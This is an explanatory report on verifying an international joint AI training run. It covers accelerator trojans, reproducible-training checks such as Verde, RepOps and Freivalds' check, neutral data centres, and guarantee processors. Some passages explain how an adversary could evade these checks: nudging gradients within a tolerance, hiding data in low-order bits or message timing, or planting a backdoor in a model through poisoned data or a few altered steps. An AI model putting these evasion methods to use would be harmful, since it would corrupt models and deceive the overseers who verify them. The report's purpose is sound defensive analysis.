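Many researchers have concluded that they should keep electronics away from a warhead's secret design altogether. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an American organisation that studies the risks of AI), quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The paper's link leads to a research article, not a review: Kemp and colleagues' *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). It proposes a way to check a warhead's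 shape and materials that protects the design without relying on electronics or software.

The best-known alternative is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed it for warheads. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it using detectors in which neutrons turn tiny droplets of liquid into bubbles, so that people can count the neutrons without electronics.

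The method hides the warhead's image by secretly preloading each detector. Suppose neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would produce 3,000 bubbles in one detector. Before the inspection, the host exposes that detector to enough neutrons to produce 7,000, which brings the total after the measurement to 10,000. The host prepares every detector in the array to reach the same total, so a genuine warhead gives a uniform result that reveals nothing about its design. A fake that produced 3,500 bubbles in that detector would bring its total to 10,500, an excess well above the chance variation of about 100.

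A host could cheat by preparing the detectors to match a fake warhead. The host must therefore prepare one set of detectors for the candidate and another for the template, a warhead already accepted as real, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which. If the host has prepared one set to match a fake, the inspector has an even chance of using it on the wrong object and exposing the fraud. After five rounds, a cheating host would have about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection.

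MIT researchers have developed related methods, including one demonstrated by Engel and Danagoulian (2019) in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. It identifies isotopes as well as shape and physically encrypts the result. The 2026 paper on neutron beams cites related research by the China Institute of Atomic Energy, so scientists in both countries are working on the idea. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) applies the idea to the detector itself, with a passive sensor that needs no trusted electronics.

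None of these methods shows that the template is a real warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the value of every measurement depends on the template being authentic. Inspectors could pick the template at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on for deterrence. A party to a joint training run that buys its reference accelerators through intermediaries relies on the same reasoning.

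### From ten instruments to 100,000 accelerators

Vintage chips are too slow to train a modern AI model. An H100 does about a quadrillion low-precision calculations in a second, which would take a 6502 several thousand years. An accelerator must be complicated to be useful, so inspectors cannot understand it as fully as they can a 6502.

Random selection also protects a cluster less than it protects a warhead inspection. When a host builds ten instruments and the inspectors use one, an altered unit will probably never measure a warhead. But if a supplier delivers 100,300 accelerators and the counterpart dissects 300, the other 100,000 all go into the cluster, so even a single altered chip will almost certainly end up there. The supplier's only worry is dissection, and by the sampling formula, 300 chips are too few to find a handful of altered ones.

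The method is much better suited to the small devices that might guard a cluster than to its accelerators. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres, such as a jointly approved firmware checker. With one checker for every eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would need 12,500. If the parties ordered 17,000 and dissected about 4,400, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten altered units, provided that inspectors could recognise the change. At $100 each, the dissected checkers would cost $440,000, although the laboratory work would probably cost more. Getting the same assurance for the accelerators would require destroying 26,000 of them, worth about $780 million.

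Even these devices could not all be as simple as the 6502, which executes fewer than a million instructions a second. A fast network link carries around 50 billion bytes in that time, so a device that records the cluster's traffic needs modern chips. One proposal relies instead on optical parts that both sides can inspect.

Neutron images are far too coarse to show a trojan in an accelerator, but an information barrier might make the supplier more willing to accept dissection. A sealed computer could compare electron microscope images of a chip from the cluster with images of one bought elsewhere and report only whether they matched, so the supplier would worry less about inspectors copying its design. However, Puschner's team still needed people to check the images and dismiss the software's false alarms. Both sides would also need to trust the sealed computer.

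A cluster is easier to inspect than a warhead in one respect. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, so the counterpart could dissect chips used in the run with less risk of exposing the weights. The parties would first have to remove or wipe any parts that retain data without power. The supplier might still object, but mainly to protect its chip design.

Arms controllers have also made more progress with simple questions than with complicated ones. New START's inspectors could use an ordinary neutron counter because they mostly wanted to know whether an object was nuclear. Inspectors of a joint training run could likewise use simple instruments to check how much power the building draws or whether a disconnected cable is carrying a signal. Those checks could limit a hidden second training job or a leak to the outside, but they cannot show that every gradient is correct.

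People can undermine a sound procedure. In an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the inspectors hadn't expected to justify their authentication tasks to the host, and confusion and friction followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. In a joint training run, a supplier allowed to ask why its counterpart wanted a particular accelerator could delay the chip's removal or learn what the inspectors suspected. The agreement could avoid this by giving the counterpart the right to take up to a fixed number of chips of its choice without explaining why.

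## Repeating the computation on another maker's chips

A counterpart could check the accelerators' results instead of opening the chips. Training is arithmetic, so anyone with the same program and the same numbers can repeat it. If the counterpart repeats part of the run on its own country's chips and gets the same results, a trojan could have altered those results only if both rivals' chips contained it.

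Cloud customers who pay a firm to train a model have a smaller version of this problem, because they cannot see whether the firm did the work honestly. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) proposed giving the same job to two providers and comparing the results. Most of the team works for Gensyn, a company that wants to let people train models on strangers' computers.

### How Verde settles a disagreement

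If the two providers return the same model, the customer accepts it. If not, a referee works out which one is wrong. The referee can be the customer, using a computer far too weak to train the model:

1. Each provider sends hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints spread evenly over the run. The referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. Both providers repeat the stretch just before that point and send 20 more hashes from within it. In a run of 100,000 steps, four rounds of this narrow the dispute to one step.
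3. A step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Each provider lists them with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs.
4. If the providers agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

The entries can also differ because one provider used the wrong operation or the wrong input. The referee can settle that from the agreed program and the earlier hashes, without computing anything.

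Recomputing a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. During the search, each provider repeats a little over 5 per cent of its own run, or about 1 per cent if it saves 100 checkpoints per round.

Verde guarantees the right answer only if at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their results match and the cheating goes undetected. Assuming that one is honest is riskier with commercial providers, who may rent the same data centre, than with rivals, since the United States and China are unlikely to plant the same trojan.

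### Why ordinary runs do not repeat exactly

The comparison works only if two honest providers get identical results, and normally they don't. AI training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 to −65,504 and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding 1 to −65,504 first gives −65,504 again, because numbers of that size are 32 apart in this format, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

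A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the grouping depends on the chip, the software and the size of the problem. Badash and colleagues report that one four-term calculation gives 0.0020, the correct answer, on Nvidia's A100 and 0 on its L40S. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a driver update can also change the last digits of a result, even if the program is unchanged.

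Chips from different makers can also give different results when they do the same operations in the same order. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them. Random number generators from different makers turn the same seed into different sequences. Each discrepancy is tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so two honest runs of the same program end with different weights.

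ByteDance's engineers could compare their GPUs with one another because they came from one maker and ran the same software. A counterpart comparing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's needs different designs to produce identical results, which is harder.

### Fixing the order of the sums

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many small products. RepOps lets the chip work on many entries at once but adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed sequence. The researchers compared its speed with PyTorch, the standard training software:

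| Job | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 66-million-weight model | T4 | 258 per cent |
| Training a 66-million-weight model | A100 (40 GB) | 312 per cent |
| Training a one-billion-weight model | T4 | 374 per cent |
| Training a one-billion-weight model | A100 (40 GB) | 67 per cent |
| Adapting an eight-billion-weight model | A100 (80 GB) | 126 per cent |

These tests used Nvidia GPUs one at a time, with 32-bit numbers. Large runs use thousands of GPUs and shorter, faster number formats.

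In September 2026 Gensyn published a complete model trained with RepOps on 48 H100s. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.6 billion weights and was trained for 80,957 steps over about a month. The team also fixed the order in which GPUs pool their gradients, and derived each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. The training data form a single stream that stays the same however many GPUs read it. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and see whether the hash matches.

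Open-1B trained about five times more slowly than it would have with ordinary PyTorch, or nearly seven times counting the hashes. At five times the length, a 90-day joint run would take 15 months. Donaghy and colleagues also call RepOps proprietary, so a counterpart would need either its source code or its own version written to the same rules. Writing its own version would be better, because two sides running the same library could both get the same wrong answer.

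### Matching Nvidia's results on a rival's chips

Open-1B's list of supported hardware doesn't include AMD's accelerators or Huawei's Ascend chips. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for getting repeatable answers from finished models. The system requires every machine to use the same GPU architecture. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results for a model's main layers on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but calls matching results between different makers' chips an open problem.

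Among data-centre accelerators, Huawei's Ascend appears to differ most from Nvidia's chips in its results. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) summarises a study in which Wen and colleagues ran 87,840 models on five makers' chips, with Nvidia's H200 as the reference. Results matched the H200's for 99.8 per cent of models on AMD's MI300X, 99.6 per cent on Intel's accelerator, 94.9 per cent on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 85.9 per cent on Apple's M4 Pro. The researchers traced disagreements to 13 faulty operations on the Ascend chip and one on Nvidia's. A Chinese counterpart repeating an H200's computation on the 910B would get many mismatches, most of them probably caused by the 910B.

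Ordinary processors offer a way around this for small models. Open-1B's steps can run on ARM processors, and Huawei designs its own ARM server chips. But the efficiency figures from Donaghy and colleagues imply about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per step, which would take a processor doing a trillion operations a second about 15 hours to repeat. A step on 100,000 accelerators would be tens of thousands of times larger.

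The counterpart could also imitate the supplier's chip instead of making both chips follow a common rule. The cluster would then train at close to full speed, and exact matching would slow only the checker, which would repeat a small share of the work. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, to learn how they add and round. An A100 adds eight of 16 products to the running total and then the other eight, while an H100 adds all 16 at once. Their simulator runs on an ordinary processor and matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random tests on small matrices.

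The result of a large matrix product also depends on how Nvidia's closed-source cuBLAS library splits it into pieces. Yang and colleagues reverse-engineered the library's arithmetic and matched its results on an H100 and two Blackwell systems in every case except those affected by a bug they found in Nvidia's version. They also report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model fully deterministic, replacing cuBLAS with its own library with little or no loss of speed in most cases. A supplier's cluster could therefore probably repeat its own work exactly without a fivefold slowdown.

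The two reconstructions are not entirely consistent. Badash and colleagues found that an H100 drops some low-order digits before adding, while Yang and colleagues assume that the sum inside each instruction is exact and found nothing to contradict this. Unusual inputs might expose the difference, and a counterpart would need to resolve it before treating a mismatch as evidence. Badash and colleagues have not yet simulated a whole model, and neither team has imitated a Huawei accelerator.

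### What a tolerance leaves for an adversary

A checker can accept small differences in results instead of requiring an exact match. *TAO* (2025) reports that three models' intermediate results typically differed between devices by only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and that the error did not grow through the layers. *OVIG* (2026) applies this approach to training. The provider commits to its record of the run, and a committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the run and accepts any result within a measured margin.

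A margin also limits how much a cheat can change the training. Suppose an altered chip nudges each of 100,000 gradients in the same direction by the largest amount allowed. If the honest gradients pointed in random directions, their sum would be about 316 times as long as one gradient, because 316 is roughly the square root of 100,000. The nudges would all line up, so with a margin of 10⁻⁵ they would add up to the length of one gradient, which hardly matters. With a margin of 0.4 per cent, the largest rounding error in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, they would add up to 400 times that length and outweigh the honest gradients.

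This model is crude, because real gradients share a direction and later training would counteract the nudge. Still, it suggests that a tolerance is much safer with 32-bit numbers than with the formats that large runs use. The image-recognition models that gave different labels on different Nvidia GPUs also show that an attacker can use rounding differences to change a model's output.

### Freivalds' check

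In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose a chip claims that A times B equals C. The checker picks a vector r, a random list of zeros and ones, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the check misses the error. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

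A wrong product of any size passes one round of the check at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that if C is wrong in column k, switching the kth number in r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of the two settings can let the error pass. Twenty independent vectors cut the chance of missing it to less than one in a million. If the checker instead works modulo a large prime and draws each number in r from all the values below that prime, the chance is at most one divided by the prime, according to *Maverick* (2026). One round with a prime near 2⁶¹ is then enough.

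The check takes less computation than repeating the work because it never multiplies two matrices together. It takes three products of a matrix and a vector, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025). For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, each of these products takes 10⁸ multiplications, so the check takes 3 × 10⁸, compared with 10¹² for the full matrix product by the standard method. Even 20 rounds of the check would take about 170 times fewer multiplications than repeating the work.

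The chip must commit to C before anyone reveals r, because a cheat who knew r could choose an error that the check would miss. The checker also needs the matrices themselves, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a hash of secret weights is not enough. At two bytes a number, the three matrices come to 600 megabytes, which take 12 milliseconds to send over a link carrying 50 gigabytes a second. An H100 could in theory compute the product in about two milliseconds, so a separate checker on that link could check only about one product in six.

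The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding weakens it. If the chip stores C in bfloat16, the rounding errors in a row of 10,000 entries add up to between a tenth and a fifth of a typical entry, and a smaller error in a single false entry could go undetected. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem. Open-1B's main layers multiply 8-bit integers and add the products exactly in 32 bits, so Freivalds' check would work on them without any allowance for rounding error if the chip output the sums before rounding them.

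### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) proposed building hardware based on this division of labour, for a designer who doesn't trust any advanced chip factory. An ASIC is a chip designed for one task. According to their slides, only five countries had leading factories on their soil, and using an old factory could make a chip worse by a factor of 10⁸ in speed, area and energy combined.

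In the Zebra system, an untrusted advanced factory makes a fast chip that returns each answer with a mathematical proof that it is correct. A trusted factory makes a slow chip that only checks the proofs. For some real computations, Zebra performed as well as or better than running the whole job on the trusted hardware. A counterpart without leading factories could still make the slow chip at home, using technology old enough that the chip can be inspected under a microscope.

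The weakness of this approach is the extra work the fast chip must do to produce a proof. A training cluster has to run much faster than a slow chip, and Nvidia and Huawei don't design their accelerators for this work. Arun and colleagues estimate that general-purpose proofs take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. They cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 125-million-weight network. Freivalds' check needs only the fast chip's normal output, so it is more practical for matrix products.

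"Proofs of learning" and "proofs of training data" need less computation. They record checkpoints and check for signs of honest work, such as traces of the claimed data in the weights. Arun and colleagues note that other researchers have defeated such methods in practice, and warn that the methods lack rigorous guarantees.

### Repeating part of a joint run

For a shared run, the counterpart would need the exact code and library versions, the data in order, the random seed, and the cluster's state before and after each step it wanted to check. The state includes the weights and the running averages the training code uses to size its updates. Each record must begin where the previous one ended. Otherwise, Baker and colleagues warn, a cheat could pass off pieces of different runs as one.

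For a model with a trillion weights, the state takes about 12 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 million terabytes. The cluster could instead hold only the previous state in memory, using about one gigabyte on each of 12,500 servers. After the cluster had committed to the result of a step, the counterpart would say whether to save that step for checking. If the counterpart announced its choice earlier, altered firmware could compute that step correctly.

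Repeating a whole step takes a lot of computation, so the counterpart could check one group of accelerators at a time. With 1,000 groups and 100,000 steps, there are 100 million pieces of work. If the supplier falsified one group's gradient at every step, then by the sampling formula, repeating 3,000 pieces at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Those pieces make up 0.003 per cent of the run. For a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators, that is about 270 accelerator-days, which would take 100 of the counterpart's chips two weeks at a fifth of the speed. Imitating Nvidia's rounding would make the check slower.

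Fewer falsifications are harder to find, but they also do less:

| What the supplier falsifies | Share of the run to repeat for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| One group at every step | 0.003 per cent |
| Every group in ten steps | 0.03 per cent |
| One group in ten steps | 26 per cent |

Ten altered steps might be enough to do harm. In the experiment on shared post-training, the attacker planted a backdoor in ten instalments, but by changing a quarter of the model's layers directly. A single group out of 1,000 could change the model as much in ten steps only by sending gradients large enough to stand out. Pooling the gradients and updating the weights are more dangerous targets, because one false result there reaches every copy of the model. Both take little arithmetic, so the counterpart should check them at every step if its links can carry the data.

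A mismatch gives the counterpart better evidence than an unexplained crash. The two sides could narrow it to one operation, as in Verde, and any third country could recompute that operation on its own hardware. This would prove that the chip gave a wrong answer, but it would not show whether a fault or sabotage caused it.

A match shows only that the cluster followed the agreed code and data. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few examples in the training data can plant a backdoor, and a perfect repetition would reproduce the backdoor. The two sides would have to search the data for such examples.

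### Secrets that a repeated step exposes or misses

To repeat a step, the counterpart needs the weights and the data, but the parties may have agreed that neither would take them away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes repeating work in a data centre that both sides trust, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a similar proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for a neutral cluster. The counterpart could also bring its own chips into the shared building. The supplier would then have to worry about hidden functions in those chips, as the counterpart does about the main cluster.

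*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeats small blocks of work inside a protected area of an ordinary processor and sends the customer only the verdict, so the weights stay on the provider's site. This protects the weights as long as the processor's maker is honest. If that maker is AMD or Intel, a Chinese counterpart would be relying on an American processor to check other American hardware.

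The main limit of this check is that matching results don't rule out a leak. An accelerator could compute every gradient correctly while its firmware sent out an encryption key through the timing of network messages, and every repeated step would still match. An off switch would also go unnoticed until someone used it.

Exact matching does remove one place to hide data. If the checker tolerates small differences, a trojan can store a secret in the last bit of each result. At one bit per weight, a single checkpoint of a trillion-weight model could hold 125 gigabytes of hidden data, and the supplier might be entitled to copy that checkpoint. If every bit has to match, the hidden data causes a mismatch in any step that the counterpart repeats.

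## A data centre and chips built under joint inspection

A counterpart that wants to repeat part of a training run needs a place to do it that the supplier will trust with the weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for this kind of checking, controlled by a third state or an international institution and inspected and monitored by both rivals. Its main purpose would be to let each side test the other's models without either revealing its secrets, but the proposal also covers larger work, including developing AI models.

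### Guards, doors and sensors

In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the building unless both sides agreed. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans and record the identity, position and connections of the equipment. Many inspectors would be present at the start, and some would return when the operator replaced failed parts, when either side demanded a visit, and at random times. Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors would monitor the building for tampering.

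The strictest version has no network connection, so couriers would bring encrypted files and deliver the decryption keys separately. This would stop an accelerator from sending data over the internet, but inspectors would still have to rule out hidden transmitters, which are getting smaller. The sensors could also leak data, because someone who measures a GPU's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it even when confidential computing is on. Inspectors should therefore see only averages.

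Both sides would read the code before it ran, and the machines would attest that they were running that code. Harack and colleagues point out that this works only if inspectors have already shown that the hardware is sound. In a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs, the counterpart would again be relying on Nvidia's keys and silicon.

Each side might also fear a raid on the building and reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that holds data. This would protect confidentiality, but it would also let either side end a joint run alone. The parties could limit the loss of work by storing encrypted checkpoints elsewhere and splitting the decryption key, so that neither could use the checkpoints without the other.

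A party that put its accelerators in a neutral data centre could not leave the agreement and keep them. Harack and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the promise to stay more credible. They suggest that rivals move their computing there gradually and in step. They also argue that the host state would gain little power, especially if several countries had such sites. That is plausible for a small site that tests models, but a training cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost about $3 billion, and a single host could threaten to close or seize it.

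Harack and colleagues think construction could begin at once, but they warn that some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They know of no civilian AI data centre thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hackers, and they expect that reaching that level of security would take years of sustained work.

### What "verifiable today" covers

Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today, but they rate rules about what data centres compute as probably verifiable only after five years of serious effort. A joint training run depends on both. Harack and colleagues divide a pooled project into supplying the resources, keeping them for their agreed purpose, and regulating how the project creates and uses AI. For regulation, they refer readers to the methods they rate as not yet ready.

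The favourable rating therefore covers claims such as "this state delivered 50,000 accelerators and nobody has taken any away", which inspectors can check by counting. It does not cover whether an accelerator calculated a gradient correctly. The European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, one of the historical examples, has the same limit as a precedent. Its members had to know where the coal and steel went, but they didn't have to check the materials for hidden functions.

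Harack and colleagues conclude that advanced semiconductors are hard to verify unless the parties build them together. Housing the supplier's GPUs at a neutral site would make them harder to swap or alter after delivery, but would not protect against a trojan already in a GPU when it arrived.

### Small clusters that both sides secure

Baker and colleagues ask for less. They propose "trusted clusters", small groups of machines that both sides could physically secure. Inspectors would use them to repeat samples of the main cluster's work and to analyse readings from its sensors.

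The small size makes it much easier to select chips carefully. Repeating samples of a run might need only about 100 chips, so the parties could buy 200, dissect 100 chosen at random and use the rest. If the supplier had altered ten of the 200, the inspectors would have a 99.9 per cent chance of dissecting at least one. The dissected chips would cost about $3 million. As in the main cluster, this would not help if the supplier had altered every chip in a way that inspectors could not recognise.

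Baker and colleagues say that trusted clusters still have to be built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and says work on it must start early. It defines a mutually trusted data centre as one that all parties are confident will not leak the work they rerun there. For a shared run, the parties would also need to be confident that the checking machines gave correct results.

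### A second processor beside the accelerator

Rivals could also leave the accelerator untrusted and place a small computer they both trust between it and the rest of the cluster. The researcher David Dalrymple developed the original version of this idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned three reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a "guarantee processor". The processor checks whether the work follows agreed rules and signs a statement of the result, without revealing the model or the data. Its design and code would be public.

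Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a stronger version called an interlock, in which all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the accelerator. The machines would form a cluster like this:

1. The parties declare which devices may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list.
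3. It creates a random session key and sends an encrypted copy to those devices only.
4. It uses the session key to encrypt everything its accelerator sends out.

A trojan could still hide data in a message, but only approved devices could decrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and encrypting its traffic to other servers about 0.5 per cent. The real slowdown could be larger, as it was when Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's encrypted NVLink.

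An interlock shows what goes into and out of an accelerator, but not whether the output is right. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main processing blocks. This is the method of repeated computation again, except that the weights never have to leave the enclosure. Here is how it might work against a trojan in the accelerator:

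| What the trojan does | What the guarantee processor could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies gradients | Repeat a random sample of the work | Errors too rare for the sample to catch |
| Hides data in messages | Encrypt them so that only approved devices can read them | Signals in the timing of messages or in power use |
| Stops the chip on an outside signal | Block messages from unapproved devices | A trojan that waits for a date or a pattern in the training data |

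The guarantee processor could remove most timing signals by sending messages at fixed intervals, though this would slow training.

The easiest place to add an interlock to existing machines is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Other firms can supply replacements, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary in its data centres. But a network card handles only the traffic between servers. The eight GPUs inside a server exchange intermediate results over NVLink, so the parties would have to treat the whole server as one untrusted machine and repeat its work as a unit.

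A guarantee processor that controls all the data can also stop the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might block the chip from running unless it receives a signed update, perhaps every three months, and that a group of states might have to approve each update. In a joint run, a state whose approval was essential could halt the work by withholding it. The parties could avoid this by using the processor only to check and report, which the design also allows.

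### What open designs publish

The counterpart would still have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from one of two open designs. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, publishes the source code for a complete security chip, including the processor, encryption circuits, firmware and tests. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a smaller block that chipmakers can build into their own products to check and report the firmware at startup.

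The published code describes what the circuits should do. Making a chip also requires a foundry's library of cells, its memory blocks, and analogue parts such as clocks and sources of randomness. Foundries usually keep these confidential, so the final layout, which inspectors need to compare with microscope pictures, stays private too. A company that uses Caliptra puts it inside a larger chip, most of which may be closed. Inspectors also can't tell from the source code whether someone at the factory kept a copy of a chip's secret key.

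A foundry can tamper with a chip without touching the public code. Dorschel and colleagues disabled memory protection in Ibex, OpenTitan's main processor, by changing only the layout.

A few foundries have published the cell libraries for old processes. The American firm SkyWater did so for its 130-nanometre process in 2020, with Google's support. Rivals could use that library to design a guarantee processor and publish its complete layout. The processor's features would be larger than those of the 90-nanometre chip on which Puschner's team found every swapped cell. It would probably be too slow to repeat the work of a GPU's processing block, but it could check firmware and sign reports.

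A design can also be public and still hide a weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers that used two published constants supplied by the National Security Agency. Anyone who knew a hidden mathematical relation between the constants could predict the generator's output after seeing a little of it, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether it knew the relation. Aarne and Petrie think rivals could prevent this by designing the processor together and justifying every choice to each other. Where a choice is arbitrary, as with these constants, the rivals could also generate the values jointly at random.

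### One processor from each side

Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals who cannot agree on one design each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in one could change the result only if the other had a matching one. Some researchers argue that rivals should not try to agree on a trusted chip at all.

Two processors protect integrity better than one but reduce availability, because either side could stop the cluster by making its own processor give a different answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors that decide by majority, which would need a third maker that neither side could pressure. They too acknowledge that a compromised processor might sabotage the chip. Both sides would also have to trust the part that compares the answers.

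The enclosure may be the hardest part to agree on. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single Nvidia B200 while keeping out probes that could read or alter the signals inside. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest American rating for resisting tampering, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. Aarne and Petrie recommend designing the enclosure jointly from scratch, because engineers understand physical defences less well than encryption. They also suggest nesting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

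In a neutral data centre, the enclosure would only need to show signs of damage, not withstand a state working on it undisturbed for months. Guards and cameras would provide much of the remaining protection.

### Watching the chips being made

Both sides could supervise the factory to check that finished processors match the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose that the factory's machines should accept only that design unless an international body authorised another. Each side would keep an observer on site and screen the staff for links to intelligence agencies. Finished chips would go in sealed packages to randomly chosen laboratories, and inspectors would thoroughly test about one device in a thousand, taking some apart.

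Aarne and Petrie calculate that such a sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered devices. With only ten altered devices, the chance would be 1 per cent, so protection would depend almost entirely on the supervision. The parties to a joint run could take a much larger sample, because they would need far fewer guarantee processors than accelerators.

A supervised factory would also give inspectors a layout that both sides had approved before manufacture, which they lack for Nvidia's or Huawei's accelerators. Inspectors would still need to show that the layout does what the source code describes. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its source code as an unsolved research problem.

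### Prototypes

The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside the chip. These measurements could help reveal undeclared work, but they cannot show that a gradient is correct. Petrie and Aarne also describe a prototype enclosure that detects intrusion by sending radio waves through its interior. Its makers had tested it only with metal probes.

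Other projects use the security features already in commercial chips. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are developing software that uses hardware keys to sign a record of how a model was trained. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without revealing confidential material, in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. These projects show that two organisations can use each other's secrets on one machine, but both must trust the chip's maker.

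As of late 2026, no one appears to have publicly tested a device that combines an open guarantee processor, a tested enclosure and control of an accelerator's data.

### Secrets, time, speed and export rules

Harack and colleagues expect firms and governments to resist joint inspection of advanced chipmaking. TSMC and Nvidia keep their lead partly through trade secrets, and their home governments would see the loss of those secrets as an economic and even a military threat. If someone found a way to inspect production without revealing the secrets, rivals could build checks into the fastest chips.

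FlexHEG avoids much of this conflict by limiting joint work to a small chip, the guarantee processor, that no company's lead depends on. The supplier could keep its accelerator design secret, and the counterpart would rely on the guarantee processor to limit what a trojan could do. That is a reasonable trade-off if the guarantee processor is secure, but small security chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke Intel's security module with a laptop in 2020, despite the module's high certification. One expert told them that outside researchers had broken every such module they could obtain. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

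Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build guarantee processors into all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop mattering, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. This is too late for their goal of deployment by 2027, so they favour adding separate parts to existing machines. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version of this approach could be ready in under two years, which now looks optimistic.

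A joint run would not have to wait for old chips to disappear elsewhere, because the parties could choose the chips for their own cluster. They might need longer to agree on the design. Britain and Norway, although allies, were still testing their much simpler warhead instrument seven years after they began.

Rivals could instead build the whole accelerator on an older process that inspectors can examine more easily, but training would be far slower. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip that could run models but not train them, did 92 trillion simple operations a second, while an H100 does about 1,980 trillion. By that measure, replacing 100,000 H100s would take more than two million older chips, which would also spend more time exchanging data. Inspectors could still miss changes, as Puschner's team did at 28 nanometres.

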